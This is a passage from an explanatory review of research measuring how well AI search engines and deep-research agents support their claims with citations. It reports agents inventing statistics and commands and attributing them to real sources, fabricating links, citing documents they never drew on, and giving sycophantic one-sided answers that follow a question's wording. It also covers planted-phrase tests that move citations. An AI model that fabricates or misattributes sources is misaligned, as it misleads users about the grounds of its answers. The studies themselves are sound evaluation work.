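*Citation accuracy* is the share of citations that point to a supporting source, or Σ(C × F) / ΣC, where C × F multiplies the grids entry by entry. Two of the four citations do, so accuracy is 50%. *Citation thoroughness* is the share of supporting pairs that the answer cites, or Σ(C × F) / ΣF. The answer cites two of five, so thoroughness is 40%. *Unsupported statements* is the share of relevant statements that no listed source supports. Only Statement 3 lacks support, so if all four statements are relevant, the rate is 25%. Statement 2 is grounded but not attributed, because the answer cites A instead of B or C.

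| Product | Citation accuracy | Unsupported statements | One-sided debate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| You.com search | 68.3% | 30.8% | 51.6% |
| Bing search | 65.8% | 23.1% | 48.7% |
| Perplexity search | 49.0% | 31.6% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4.5 search | 39.8% | 47.0% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 search | 31.4% | 58.9% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5 research | 79.1% | 12.5% | 54.7% |
| You.com research | 72.3% | 74.6% | 63.1% |
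| You.com ARI (a second research mode) | 39.3% | 62.9% | 0.0% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% | 94.8% |
| Perplexity research | 58.0% | 97.5% | 63.1% |
| Gemini research | 50.3% | 53.6% | 80.1% |

The paper summarizes citation accuracy as 40% to 80%, but GPT-5 search falls clearly below that range. Gemini's accuracy is 40.3% in the discussion but 50.3% in the results table.

The figures for unsupported statements are harder to trust. Perplexity's research mode supposedly had no support for 97.5% of its relevant statements, yet 58% of its citations were accurate. Any statement with an accurate citation has support, so nearly all the accurate citations would have to be on statements the judge had classed as irrelevant, which are typically introductions and conclusions. Alternatively, the two averages might cover different sets of answers. For three products (GPT-5's two modes and ARI),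 the share of relevant statements and the share of unsupported ones also add up to exactly 100%, which does not follow from the definitions. There may be an error in the calculation or the table.

The judge also adds uncertainty. Its verdicts correlated at 0.62 with human labels on 100 pairs of statements and sources. If those labels split evenly between "supported" and "not supported", the judge and the humans would agree on about 81% of pairs.

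### One-sided answers to debate questions

Of the 303 questions, 168 came from ProCon, a nonpartisan website about contested issues. These questions are worded to favor one side, as in "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" An answer counts as one-sided unless it contains statements both for and against the position in the question, so one sentence on the other side is enough to pass. Ten of the eleven products still gave one-sided answers to about half or more of these questions. The exception was ARI, which gave no one-sided answers and listed an average of 199 sources per answer.

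Narayanan Venkit and colleagues show that GPT-5's research mode gives one-sided answers to both the "pro" and the "con" version of the same debate. They regard this as sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. A one-sided answer is responsive when someone asks why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels, since the question asks for only one side of the argument, but it is a problem that the answer then depends on the wording.

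Answers from research modes were worded less confidently. Perplexity's search mode gave one-sided, highly confident answers to 82% of debate questions, compared with 6% for its research mode.

Citation accuracy would not reveal any of this. The one-sidedness measure does, but it uses only the finished answer, so it can't show whether an agent left out opposing sources it had found or never looked for them.

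### FACT, and why OpenAI scored 78% and Claude 94%

Du and colleagues call their citation test FACT, for Factual Abundance and Citation Trustworthiness. They ran it on 100 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, across 22 fields. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, extracts each cited statement and the URL of the page it cites. If several statements repeat the same fact from the same page, the judge keeps only one. It then reads the page's text and decides whether it supports the statement. The score for each task is the fraction of these statement-page pairs in which the page supports the statement, or zero if the report cites nothing. Citation accuracy is the average score over all tasks.

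| System | Citation accuracy | Supported citations per report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 94.0% | 9.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 93.7% | 32.5 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 90.2% | 31.3 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 81.4% | 111.2 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 78.0% | 40.8 |
| Perplexity Sonar Reasoning Pro | 39.4% | 8.4 |

Judge error doesn't explain the gap between OpenAI and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In a check on 100 pairs, the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with 96% of human "support" verdicts and 92% of human "not support" verdicts. If those rates hold for every system, the correction described in the previous section raises OpenAI's figure from 78% to about 80% and Claude's from 94% to about 98%.

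The systems' accuracy differs partly because some cite much more than others. Dividing the second column by the first gives roughly 10 citations per report for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 52 for OpenAI, so a reader would find on average less than one bad citation in a Claude 3.5 report and about a dozen in an OpenAI report. A system that makes a few safe claims has fewer chances to go wrong. Du and colleagues also limited models with search tools to five rounds of searching where the software allowed it, and Onweller and colleagues found in their experiment that citations were less well supported when agents searched more. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet had nearly as many supported citations as OpenAI at almost the same accuracy as Claude 3.5, and Sonar Reasoning Pro had low accuracy with very few supported citations. So the systems also differ in how carefully they cite, though the data can't show why.

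FACT scores also don't cover claims without a citation. On ResearcherBench, OpenAI Deep Research scored 0.84 on whether its cited claims were supported, but 0.34 on how much of its content had citations.

FACT and DeepTRACE disagree much more about some products than others.

| Product | FACT | *ResearcherBench* | *ReportBench* | DeepTRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI research agent | 78% | 84% | 79% | 79% |
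| Gemini research agent | 81% | 86% | 73% | 50% |
| Perplexity research agent | 90% | 85% | – | 58% |

Gemini and Perplexity drop by about 30 points between FACT and DeepTRACE, while OpenAI's result barely changes, even though DeepTRACE tested a version with GPT-5. DeepTRACE's leading debate questions might explain the drops, since an agent defending a position may claim more than its sources support. The products may also have changed in the roughly four months between the tests, since companies update them without notice. The two tests used different judges as well, and DeepTRACE's matched human judgments less closely.

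*A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), which proposes a new design for research agents, notes that FACT judges each citation alone and so may penalize a claim that combines several sources. DeepTRACE also judges citations this way, but this probably doesn't explain these results, because the Gemini and Perplexity agents averaged only 0.2 citations per statement in DeepTRACE, so few of their statements can have had several. The same paper warns that citing duplicate or low-quality pages can inflate FACT's count of supported citations. A successor benchmark, DeepResearch Bench II, has replaced FACT with a test of whether the report contains the relevant facts. Researchers still use the original, as in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (October 2026).

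### One in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews

The largest of these audits covers Google's AI Overviews, which people don't have to choose to see. Google reports that they have more than two billion users. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery sent Google 55,393 trending queries over 40 days in spring 2026 and got an overview for 7,583 of them. They used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, to split the overviews into claims and compare each claim with the text of all the pages the overview cited.

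| Label | Share of claims | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 84.6% | A cited page directly supports the claim |
| Vague | 4.4% | The cited pages support it only in broader terms |
| Ambiguous | 1.4% | The cited pages conflict |
| Incorrect | 2.7% | A cited page contradicts the claim |
| Omitted | 7.0% | No cited page addresses it |

The last three add up to 11.0%, or about one claim in nine. One overview listed AXS as a seller of Coachella tickets, but no cited page mentioned AXS. Another described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, but according to its source the spacecraft would only loop around it. Only 42% of overviews had support for every claim.

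The 11% could be too high. The checker skipped YouTube, Reddit and other social platforms, which account for about 14% of the citations. If those pages supported every incorrect or omitted claim in the overviews that cite them, the rate would fall to 5.3%. That assumption is very generous, because a claim that one page contradicts is still a problem even if another page supports it. If the skipped pages supported only the omitted claims, the rate would be about 6.7%. The delay before the checker fetched the pages caused some other failures. Only 48% of claims passed for weather and other climate queries, largely because the forecasts had changed in the meantime.

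The rate could also be too low. The "vague" label covers claims that require some inference. One overview gave an end time for the 2026 Oscars, but the cited pages gave one only for the 2025 ceremony, along with the usual length of the show. A strict evaluator would reject this claim, and counting every vague claim as unsupported raises the rate to 15.4%. The checker matched human labels on 98 of 100 claims and rated the other two as better supported than the human labels did. But the sample contained only 20 claims from each category, very few for the 82,933 that the checker labeled "clear".

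The overviews appear better supported than the search products in DeepTRACE, where 23% to 59% of relevant statements had no support in any listed source. However, the overviews answered much easier questions. About half of the trending queries were about sports, and a score or kickoff time is simpler to report than the case against alternative energy.

### Links to pages that don't exist

A citation can also fail because there is no page at the address. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, by Delip Rao, Eric Wong and Chris Callison-Burch, measures this kind of failure, but not whether working pages support the claims that cite them. A link is *non-resolving* if it returns an error or fails to connect, excluding errors that usually mean a site is blocking automated visitors. A non-resolving link is *hallucinated* if the Wayback Machine,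 an archive of the web, has no copy of the page. If the archive has a copy, the page once existed and the link is *stale*.

Across ten systems, 5.4% to 18.5% of links did not resolve and 3.0% to 13.3% were hallucinated. Gemini Deep Research had the highest rate of both. For OpenAI Deep Research, 10.1% of links did not resolve but only 3.5% were hallucinated, so most of its dead links had once worked. None of the dead links from four OpenAI models with search had an archived copy. Rao and colleagues think this is consistent with the models writing addresses without taking them from their search results, though they can't confirm it from outside the systems.

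In the reported results, research agents hallucinated links more often than models with a search tool (10.7% against 4.8%). The difference comes entirely from Gemini, which supplied 73% of the agents' links. OpenAI's agent hallucinated links less often than most of the models with a search tool.

Du and colleagues collected these reports in April and May 2025, so the results don't describe 2026 systems. The paper appeared in April 2026, and some pages may have disappeared after the agents cited them. Rao and colleagues call their hallucination rates lower bounds, but gaps in the archive inflate the rates, because a real page that was never archived looks invented once it goes offline. They also tested newer models on questions from 32 academic fields, and 9.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links, 8.5% of GPT-5.1's and 4.2% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's did not resolve. Claude's rate was 17.4% in medicine.

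Systems can also cite real sources that are irrelevant to the topic. *BizSage* (2026), which introduces a research system for business scholars, checks citations against a registry of published work. The new system fabricated none of its 894 references, and two rival systems fabricated only five and two, respectively. But about 40% of the real references from one of the rivals came from unrelated fields.

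### Audits of news answers

In March 2025, Columbia University's Tow Center tested eight AI search engines and judged all of them bad at citing news (*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, Columbia Journalism Review). Later that year, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries evaluated answers for a much broader EBU study. They found at least one significant problem of some kind in 45% of answers, and major inaccuracies in 20%.

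Sourcing was the most common problem, affecting 31% of answers. Unlike the citation rates above, this figure counts whole answers and includes missing attributions as well as wrong or misleading ones. Gemini raised the average. According to the EBU and BBC, 72% of its answers had a significant sourcing problem, compared with less than 25% for every other assistant. If each assistant gave the same number of answers, the other three averaged about 17%.

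Two audits from 2026 tested how AI systems handle misinformation, but didn't measure whether the sources they cited supported their claims. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports a test by NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. Chatbots mostly debunked false stories that foreign governments had spread, and the AI summaries above search results did worse. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. None repeated the core misinformation on the sensitive civic topics, but they were inconsistent about attributing claims to sources.

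### How people compare

Google's 11% is lower than the 26.5% of cited claims in Wikipedia biographies that Walden and colleagues found unsupported, but the Google figure comes from a more lenient test. It counts a claim as supported if any page cited in the overview supports it, and a typical overview cites eight, while the Wikipedia study considered only the pages cited for the claim's own sentence.

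The research agents' failure rates of 10% to 50% are more comparable to Wikipedia's, since those audits also check a statement against its own citation. Wikipedia's rate falls within that range, so it isn't clear that the agents cite less accurately than volunteer editors do. Settling this would require having people and agents write reports on the same subjects and applying the same rules and judge to both.

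## At which step of an agent's work do the errors enter?

A developer can't tell from a finished report's support rate which part of the system to fix. An unsupported sentence may come from a search that missed the right page, bad notes or a citation lost in the final draft. Studies that follow agents step by step find relatively few errors when a model extracts information from a single page or summarizes it, and many more when it combines several sources or commits to a conclusion. The studies disagree about which of these later steps causes the most errors, partly because they use different rules to attribute an error to a step.

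### Searchers, researchers and orchestrators

Many research systems divide the work among several agents, each of which has its own instructions and sees only part of the material. A *searcher* gets pages from a search engine and reduces them to extracts or short summaries. A *researcher* turns these into notes on one part of the question, with citations. An *orchestrator* assigns the work, reads the notes and assembles the report. Some systems add a planner or a separate writer. The names also vary. For example, the pipeline of Câmara and colleagues uses parallel readers as searchers and an aggregator as the researcher.

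Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, a 2025 account of Claude's research feature, calls compression the essence of search. Subagents search in parallel, and each condenses its findings for a lead agent. Another agent then reads the report and the documents to decide where the citations belong.

This arrangement lets a system read more than one model could hold at once, but each handover has to preserve both the content and the citations. In MS-Agent, an open-source system, the agents write notes with codes such as "02e74b", and each note lists the web addresses of its sources. Later agents cite the codes, which the system should replace with the addresses in the final report. Sometimes it doesn't, and the reader sees a code that they can't trace to a source.

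*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) measured how much repeated summarizing reduces what agents learn, using 56 small puzzle worlds with hidden rules. In one condition, a single agent played eight rounds and kept its whole history. In another, a chain of eight agents played one round each and passed on a note of at most 300 characters. All six models learned less in the chain. The loss disappeared when each agent received the complete record, so changing agents was not the cause. When the writer of each note could read the complete record but still had only 300 characters, the chain recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the worlds where it was largest. Most of the loss therefore came from summarizing earlier summaries. Liu's agents were passing on rules they had worked out, not facts from web pages, so the percentages don't apply to research reports.

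A single agent can have the same problem if it summarizes its own history to save space. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) gives an example in which a model writes a plan into such a summary, and the agent later can't tell the plan from a fact it learned from its environment.

### Testing each agent against its own inputs

*Who is the Agent to Blame?*, published by Eran Hirsch and colleagues in August 2026, traces citation errors to the agents that made them. The team studied the three top-ranked open-source systems on the DeepResearch Bench leaderboard: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. They used logs of what every agent received and wrote during each run.

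Hirsch and colleagues compare each agent's sentences with that agent's inputs instead of the cited pages, and assume the inputs are correct. If one agent writes a false note and another accurately repeats it, only the first fails. The judge model, GPT-5 mini, applies four tests in order.

| Test | Error if the sentence fails | Example from AI-Q |
|---|---|---|
| Do the agent's inputs fully support the sentence? | Hallucination | A researcher invented commands for a Google cloud service and cited Google's real documentation |
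| Do they still support it without the passages that have no citation? | Uncited input reliance | The orchestrator took a point about explaining investment models from an uncited note |
| Does the sentence have a citation? | Uncited output | A note cited Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 shareholder letter, and the orchestrator repeated the point without the citation |
| Do its citations cover the inputs it needs? | Insufficient citations | A researcher cited a PwC press release for a $1 billion investment and for the percentage of annual income this represented, but the release did not give the percentage |

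A sentence gets the label of the first test it fails, so one that is both unsupported and uncited counts only as a hallucination. One unsupported detail is enough to fail the first test. Verbatim extracts get a simpler test of whether the full page supports the extract or the extract leaves out necessary context.

### One sentence traced to its origin

Hirsch and colleagues trace each error back from a report sentence that the cited pages don't fully support. They apply the four tests to the agent that wrote the sentence. If it fails, they attribute the error to that agent and stop. If it passes, they apply the same tests to the agent that supplied the supporting passage, and continue back until an agent fails or they reach an original page.

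One AI-Q report described US Space Force plans to put tracking data on objects between the Earth and the Moon into shared databases, and it cited three real articles. The orchestrator passed because it had accurately summarized a researcher's note and kept the citations. The researcher also passed because it had restated an answer from the search service and attached the URLs that came with it.

The error entered in the search service's summary of the pages it had found. The summary mentioned putting the data into shared databases, but none of the pages did. Two agents then repeated the claim faithfully, and it reached the report with three citations to articles on the right subject.

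Summarizing can also make a made-up claim harder to spot. The researcher in the table invented commands for the Google service, and the orchestrator left them out and wrote only that the service could adjust capacity on a schedule. This statement also passed the test because the researcher's note supported it. A programmer would have discovered the problem at once by trying the commands, but can't check the general statement that way.

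### Why the orchestrator gets most of the blame

Hirsch and colleagues ran each system on 20 questions and sampled up to ten sentences or extracts per agent for each question. The upper rows of this table give the share of these samples that contained a mistake.

| | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher, verbatim extracts | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Searcher, written summaries | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
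| Researcher | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter (drafts the chapters) | – | 61.6% | – |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |
| *Final errors traced to the orchestrator* | 84.7% | 52.6% | 100% |
| *Citation recall of the final report* | 58.7% | 28.5% | 7.1% |

AI-Q's researcher agent made mistakes more than twice as often as its orchestrator, yet 84.7% of the errors in the final reports were traced to the orchestrator. The mistake rates cover everything each agent wrote, including notes that the orchestrator never used, whereas the tracing covers only the erroneous sentences in the final reports.

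The tracing rule also tends to attribute errors to the last agent. If a researcher agent invents a fact and the orchestrator then drops its citation, tracing stops at the orchestrator and misses the invention. If a researcher agent forgets a citation, the error is still attributed to the orchestrator because it used the uncited note.

This rule can't explain the whole difference, though. If the notes behind the final reports were as bad as the researcher's notes in general, the orchestrator would introduce errors into about 31 of every 100 report sentences, and about 49 of the other 69 would contain a researcher's mistake. The orchestrator would then cause 39% of the failures, and 80 sentences would fail, when in fact about 41 did. The notes behind the reports must have been better than the rest, perhaps because the orchestrator picked the better-supported ones. Some of the researcher's "hallucinations"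 may also have been accurate, because the method compares a researcher's sentence with the extracts it received but compares the final sentence with the whole page.

The systems also differed in the kinds of final errors they made. About 70% of the errors traced to AI-Q's orchestrator were citation mistakes and the rest were hallucinations, while 99% of those traced to MS-Agent's orchestrator were citation mistakes. MS-Agent's reports are therefore probably more accurate than its 28.5% recall suggests, since the evaluation ignored any citation to an internal note code, even if the note supported the claim. TrajectoryKit has a more serious problem, because 95% of its final errors were hallucinations. Its orchestrator repeatedly invented precise statistics and attributed them to sources that didn't contain them. On a separate measure of report quality, TrajectoryKit was still competitive with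 MS-Agent.

To check the method, two annotators labeled each of 50 AI-Q sentences by hand, and a third settled disagreements. The method gave exactly the same label 76% of the time, with a kappa of 0.62. It also chose the same supporting passages as the annotators for 75% of the relevant sentences, and the tracing follows those passages backward. If each choice were right 75% of the time, independently of the others, three in a row would all be right only 42% of the time. Errors attributed to the orchestrator are less affected by this problem because the method reaches the orchestrator first. The check did not cover the other two systems.

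### Model strength and the difficulty of the job

Hirsch and colleagues suspect that the kind of error depends largely on the strength of the underlying model. AI-Q runs its orchestrator on GPT-5.2 and its researcher on Nemotron Nano 30B, a much smaller model. Hallucinations made up 31% of the orchestrator's mistakes and 79% of the researcher's. MS-Agent also uses its strongest model as orchestrator, and none of that agent's sampled mistakes were hallucinations. TrajectoryKit uses the small model gpt-oss-20b for every job, and hallucinations were the most common mistake in each.

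Nobody has tested this explanation by changing the models within one of these systems, as Hirsch and colleagues acknowledge. The agents also have different jobs. MS-Agent's searcher, which summarizes one page at a time, runs on GPT-5 nano, the weakest model in that system, but made mistakes in 0.9% of its summaries, the lowest rate in the table. AI-Q's search service summarizes all the pages it returns for a query, and 62.0% of its sentences had a mistake. A weak model with one page to summarize may do better than a stronger one that has to keep several sources apart.

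### Two changes to AI-Q

Based on this diagnosis, Hirsch and colleagues tested two repairs separately on 50 questions. The first replaced the researchers' notes with the original extracts from the pages they cited, so that the orchestrator worked from AI-Q's most reliable material. The second added a sentence telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information.

| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
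|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% ± 3.9 | 87.6% ± 3.0 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Extracts instead of notes | 69.7% ± 4.1 | 94.1% ± 2.0 | 52.4 ± 0.7 |
| Added instruction | 69.6% ± 3.2 | 91.0% ± 2.3 | 52.6 ± 0.6 |

The numbers after the ± signs are standard errors, which indicate how much a result might vary with a different sample of questions. Both changes raised recall by about five points. If the samples were independent, the standard error of each difference would also be five or six points, so gains of this size could easily be chance. All three versions answered the same questions, and comparing them question by question could give a more precise answer, but the paper doesn't report that comparison. (The original scores 64.5% here and 58.7% in the earlier table because the earlier test used only 20 of these questions.)

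The instruction did change the kind of mistake the orchestrator made. Uncited output fell from 48% to 13% of its errors, but citation mistakes as a whole fell only from 70% to 60%. The orchestrator apparently added citations more often but still left out some that a sentence needed. The share of errors attributed to the researcher rose from 14.8% to 23.0%, as one would expect if fewer orchestrator errors were hiding the researcher's.

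### Sources the agent never finds

Tracing starts from sentences in the report, so it can't detect evidence that the search missed. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) separates the two problems, using an agent small enough to run on a laptop. Its model has 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

Chaganti turned 63 machine learning papers into research questions and treated the works each paper cited as the right sources for its question. Each question had an average of 17.7 right sources, all in a fixed collection of 1,062 documents. The agent either searched the collection or received the right sources directly. It saw between 400 and 1,500 characters of each source.

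*Support* is the share of cited claims that the cited source supports. Chaganti multiplies it by the share of the right papers that the report cites:

coverage = support × (right papers cited / all right papers).

If half of a report's cited claims are supported and it cites 40% of the right papers, its coverage is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Chaganti calls the second factor "citation recall", but ALCE uses that term for a different measure.

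| Sources | Characters shown | Support | Share of right papers cited | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found by search | 400 | 0.446 | 0.403 | 0.179 |
| Found by search | 1,500 | 0.581 | 0.396 | 0.222 |
| Right papers supplied | 400 | 0.367 | 0.625 | 0.225 |
| Right papers supplied | 1,500 | 0.580 | 0.604 | 0.328 |

Showing the agent more of each source raised support to about 0.58, whether or not it had the right papers. Scores from a second judge model rose similarly for the retrieved sources, from 0.44 to 0.61, although the two judges agreed on only 75% of individual claims. With retrieved sources, coverage stayed near 0.22 once the agent saw at least 800 characters. The search found 43% of the right papers, and the agent cited over 90% of those.

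Four hundred characters is about 60 words, often less than a whole abstract, so part of the improvement may come from letting the agent read past the opening. Chaganti notes that the experiment can't separate the effect of the amount of text from that of its position in the paper. More text doesn't always help. In the search-depth experiment in *Cited but Not Verified*, support fell as agents made more tool calls, but those agents were collecting more pages, while Chaganti's agent saw more of each one.

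Unsupported claims lowered this agent's coverage more than its poor search did. Supplying the right papers raised coverage from 0.222 to 0.328, but according to the formula, coverage would rise to about 0.40 with the same search results if every cited claim were supported. This casts doubt on Chaganti's conclusion that retrieval limits coverage and is the only remaining way to raise it. Coverage also depends on one group of researchers' list of the right papers, so a report that cites other good papers scores lower even if it misrepresents nothing.

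In a separate test with short reports, Chaganti tried repairing the finished reports by removing unsupported claims, rewriting them or changing their citations. These methods raised support from 0.44 to between 0.66 and 0.69 but lowered the share of right papers cited from 0.39 to between 0.27 and 0.30, so coverage rose only from 0.168 to between 0.184 and 0.197.

A missed document can also affect later searches. *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) gives the example of a question about the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. The first useful passage names Linda Lingle but doesn't mention her party. Without that passage, the agent lacks the name it needs to look up the party. The researchers removed documents one at a time from an agent's runs on 1,000 questions and let the agent continue each time. About 36% of the documents helped the agent's search even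 though they didn't help a model answer the question directly, or 27% under a different measure of direct usefulness. The agent was a 7-billion-parameter model answering questions that usually need facts from two articles, so the share may differ in longer research.

### Planning, searching and summarizing

Companies don't release full logs of their commercial agents' runs, but most of these agents display some of their work. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) used these displays to reconstruct runs from five commercial agents, and also studied an open-source agent from Salesforce. They chose 75 of the 100 questions in their benchmark, DeepHalluBench, because two other agents had made many errors on them, and altered the other 25 so that no answer exists. The error rates below are therefore higher than one would expect in everyday use.

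| Agent | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims | Steps that departed from the request | Requirements neglected | Steps built on an earlier error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 3.9% | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 3.1% | 18.4% | 0.2% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 1.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | – | – | – |
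| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 2.2% | 28.5% | 0.9% |

The first two columns measure errors in summarizing, both in the agents' interim findings and in their final reports. A fabricated claim isn't grounded, while a misattributed claim is grounded but not attributed. The other three columns measure errors in planning, and Grok doesn't display its planning. Agents seldom took a step that contradicted the request, but they often ignored part of it. For example, an agent asked to find full-time jobs might search for jobs of any kind.

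Zhan and colleagues treat the search engine as outside the agent, so they judge searching by whether the agent used the best of what it retrieved. Agents used much less material from later searches, even when those searches found more relevant pages, although an agent that already has an answer has good reason to ignore some later results. Agents were also more likely to ignore points that appeared in few passages. Among the most relevant groups of passages, they ignored 84% of the small groups and 74% of the large ones. Repetition on the web may therefore influence what gets into a report.

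The evidence that early errors spread is weaker than it first appears. Zhan and colleagues linked two errors if the later one followed from the earlier one. For Gemini and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that started such a chain occurred in the first third of the run. But if errors were spread evenly over a run and paired at random, the earlier error in each pair would still fall in the first third 56% of the time. If an agent repeats an erroneous claim in its final report, the repetition may also count as a second error. A more harmful kind of spread, in which an agent plans its next step around something false, affected fewer than 2% of steps (last column of the table).

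Zhan and colleagues also replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in the Salesforce agent and ran it on 20 questions. The share of propagated errors that came late in the run stayed about the same (43.4% and 42.7%), as did the agent's preference for early search results. They conclude that the agent's design matters as well as the model. This doesn't contradict Hirsch and colleagues' explanation, because the comparison covers the timing of errors, not their number or type.

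### Committing to an answer too early

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, found cases where an agent committed to a wrong candidate early and the error carried through to its answer. In one run, the agent had to identify a snooker match from a list of clues about the players and the referee. It settled on the 2021 UK Championship final before checking all the clues. One clue gave a range of years in which the losing player had turned professional, but the agent matched it to Zhao Xintong, who had won. It then looked for evidence about that match's referee instead of considering other matches, and gave the wrong match as its answer.

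Wang and colleagues collected 2,790 runs by agents using GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and divided each run into segments such as searching, checking a source or choosing an answer. Language models proposed a list of errors, and experts reviewed it and added others. The experts found errors in 2.9% of retrieval segments, 60.5% of segments where the agent decided between candidates, and 51.8% of segments where it wrote its final answer.

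These rates depend on what counts as an error. A failed search counts only if it leads to a bad judgment, which keeps the retrieval error rate low. An agent that repeats an earlier mistake in its final answer makes a second error under these rules, but it would pass Hirsch and colleagues' test if it repeated its input accurately. The tasks also have short, definite answers, so choosing between candidate answers matters more than it would in a long report.

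Of the runs that reached the right answer, 36.9% contained at least one error, such as relying on a claim that the agent had never verified. Finding the first error in a run is hard to automate. On 1,000 of the runs, GPT-5.4 identified the first error 14.9% of the time when it only read the run. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, at 24.1%, using a method that tracks each claim and its evidence.

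## Did the model use the source it cites?

A cited page can fully support a claim that the model took from memory. Support tests can't detect this, because they compare only the finished sentence with the source. Researchers change the retrieved text and run the model again to find out whether the page affected what the model wrote. In one test on small models, between 1% and 16% of claims came from memory. In another, pasting four words into an unrelated passage sometimes moved a citation to that passage.

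### The capital of Germany

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful if it meets three conditions:

1. The model retrieved the cited document.
2. The document supports the statement.
3. The document causally affected the statement.

The second condition is that the cited document supports the answer, and the third is that the model used the document to produce the answer. In the paper's example, a user asks for the capital of Germany, and the model has one document saying that the capital is Berlin and another saying that Berlin has the best nightlife. The model might read the answer in the first document and cite it, which is faithful. It might already know the answer, look for a document that agrees and cite the first one. Or it might know the answer and cite the nightlife document because it contains the word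 "Berlin".

Wallat and colleagues call it *post-rationalization* when a model answers from memory and then finds a document to cite. The nightlife citation would fail a support test, but the test can't detect post-rationalization with the first document, because the output is exactly the same as if the model had read the answer there.

Systems that write an answer first and attach sources afterward post-rationalize by design. It is harder to tell whether a system used the sources it cites when it searches first and cites as it writes.

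*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) draws a similar distinction. A corroborative attribution depends only on whether the source agrees with the text, so it would still hold if another model had written the same sentence. A contributive attribution identifies what led the model to its output. The paper is about training data, but later work uses the same terms for retrieved pages.

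Causal influence is hard to define when the model has two ways of getting the answer. Suppose it learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, and the cited document contains the same fact. If someone removes the document, the model still answers "Berlin", which suggests that the document had no effect, even though the model may have copied the word from it when it was there. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is abstract and propose two practical conditions for a faithful citation. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should change its statement or get it from somewhere else. If someone adds irrelevant text and the answer stays the same, the citation should stay the same too.

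### Planting a phrase

Wallat and colleagues tested the condition about irrelevant text on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents with citations. The model answered questions people had typed into a search engine, using five short Wikipedia passages for each. The researchers took a phrase the model had cited, usually only two to four tokens long (such as "Emperor penguin"), pasted it into a different document and ran the model again. A bare name in an unrelated passage isn't evidence, so they treated a citation to that passage as a sign of post-rationalization.

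| Document that received the phrase | Cases built | Model cited it for the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Random document | 1,344 | 12% |
| Document the model had judged relevant but not cited | 702 | 57% |
| Document the model had cited for something else | 829 | 55% |

The paper's abstract reports that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. That figure is the highest of the three rates, and it measures how often the model cited a planted document. It isn't the share of the model's ordinary citations that were unfaithful.

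The percentages also appear to leave out runs in which the model didn't repeat the phrase. The 12% is 116 out of 936, but there were 1,344 random-document cases. The 936 is about 70% of those, and the phrase reappeared in 63% to 70% of runs. If the 57% has the same kind of denominator, the model cited the planted document in about 36% to 40% of all 702 cases. Command R+ can attach several citations to one phrase, so the planted document may sometimes have been cited alongside the original source instead of replacing it.

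### Four words in a Batman cartoon

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a control. Their main model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, received five passages per question and had to end every sentence with exactly one citation. Khan and Bhuyan took the four consecutive words with the most letters from a sentence in the model's answer and added them to the end of another passage. The model could cite only one passage per sentence, so it had to drop the original citation to cite the altered passage.

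In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in "The Dark Knight" and cited a passage about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon that otherwise mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, even though the Ledger passage was still available.

When Khan and Bhuyan added the words to a passage the model hadn't cited, the citation moved in 14.0% of cases on Natural Questions (the dataset Wallat and colleagues used), 9.1% on QAMPARI, 14.8% on HAGRID and 2.9% on RAGTruth. The first three datasets use Wikipedia, while RAGTruth uses other web pages and produces longer answers. Khan and Bhuyan can't tell which difference explains its lower rate.

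The control measures how often the model cites the same passage without the four added words. In this version of the test, this rate has to be zero. Removing the words restores the original prompt, and the model always picks its most likely next word, so it repeats its original answer, which didn't cite that passage for that claim. Every citation that moved therefore did so because of the added words.

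Without a control, another version of the test would have given a very misleading result. These are the baseline model's counts for Natural Questions:

| Where the words went | What counted | With the words | Without them |
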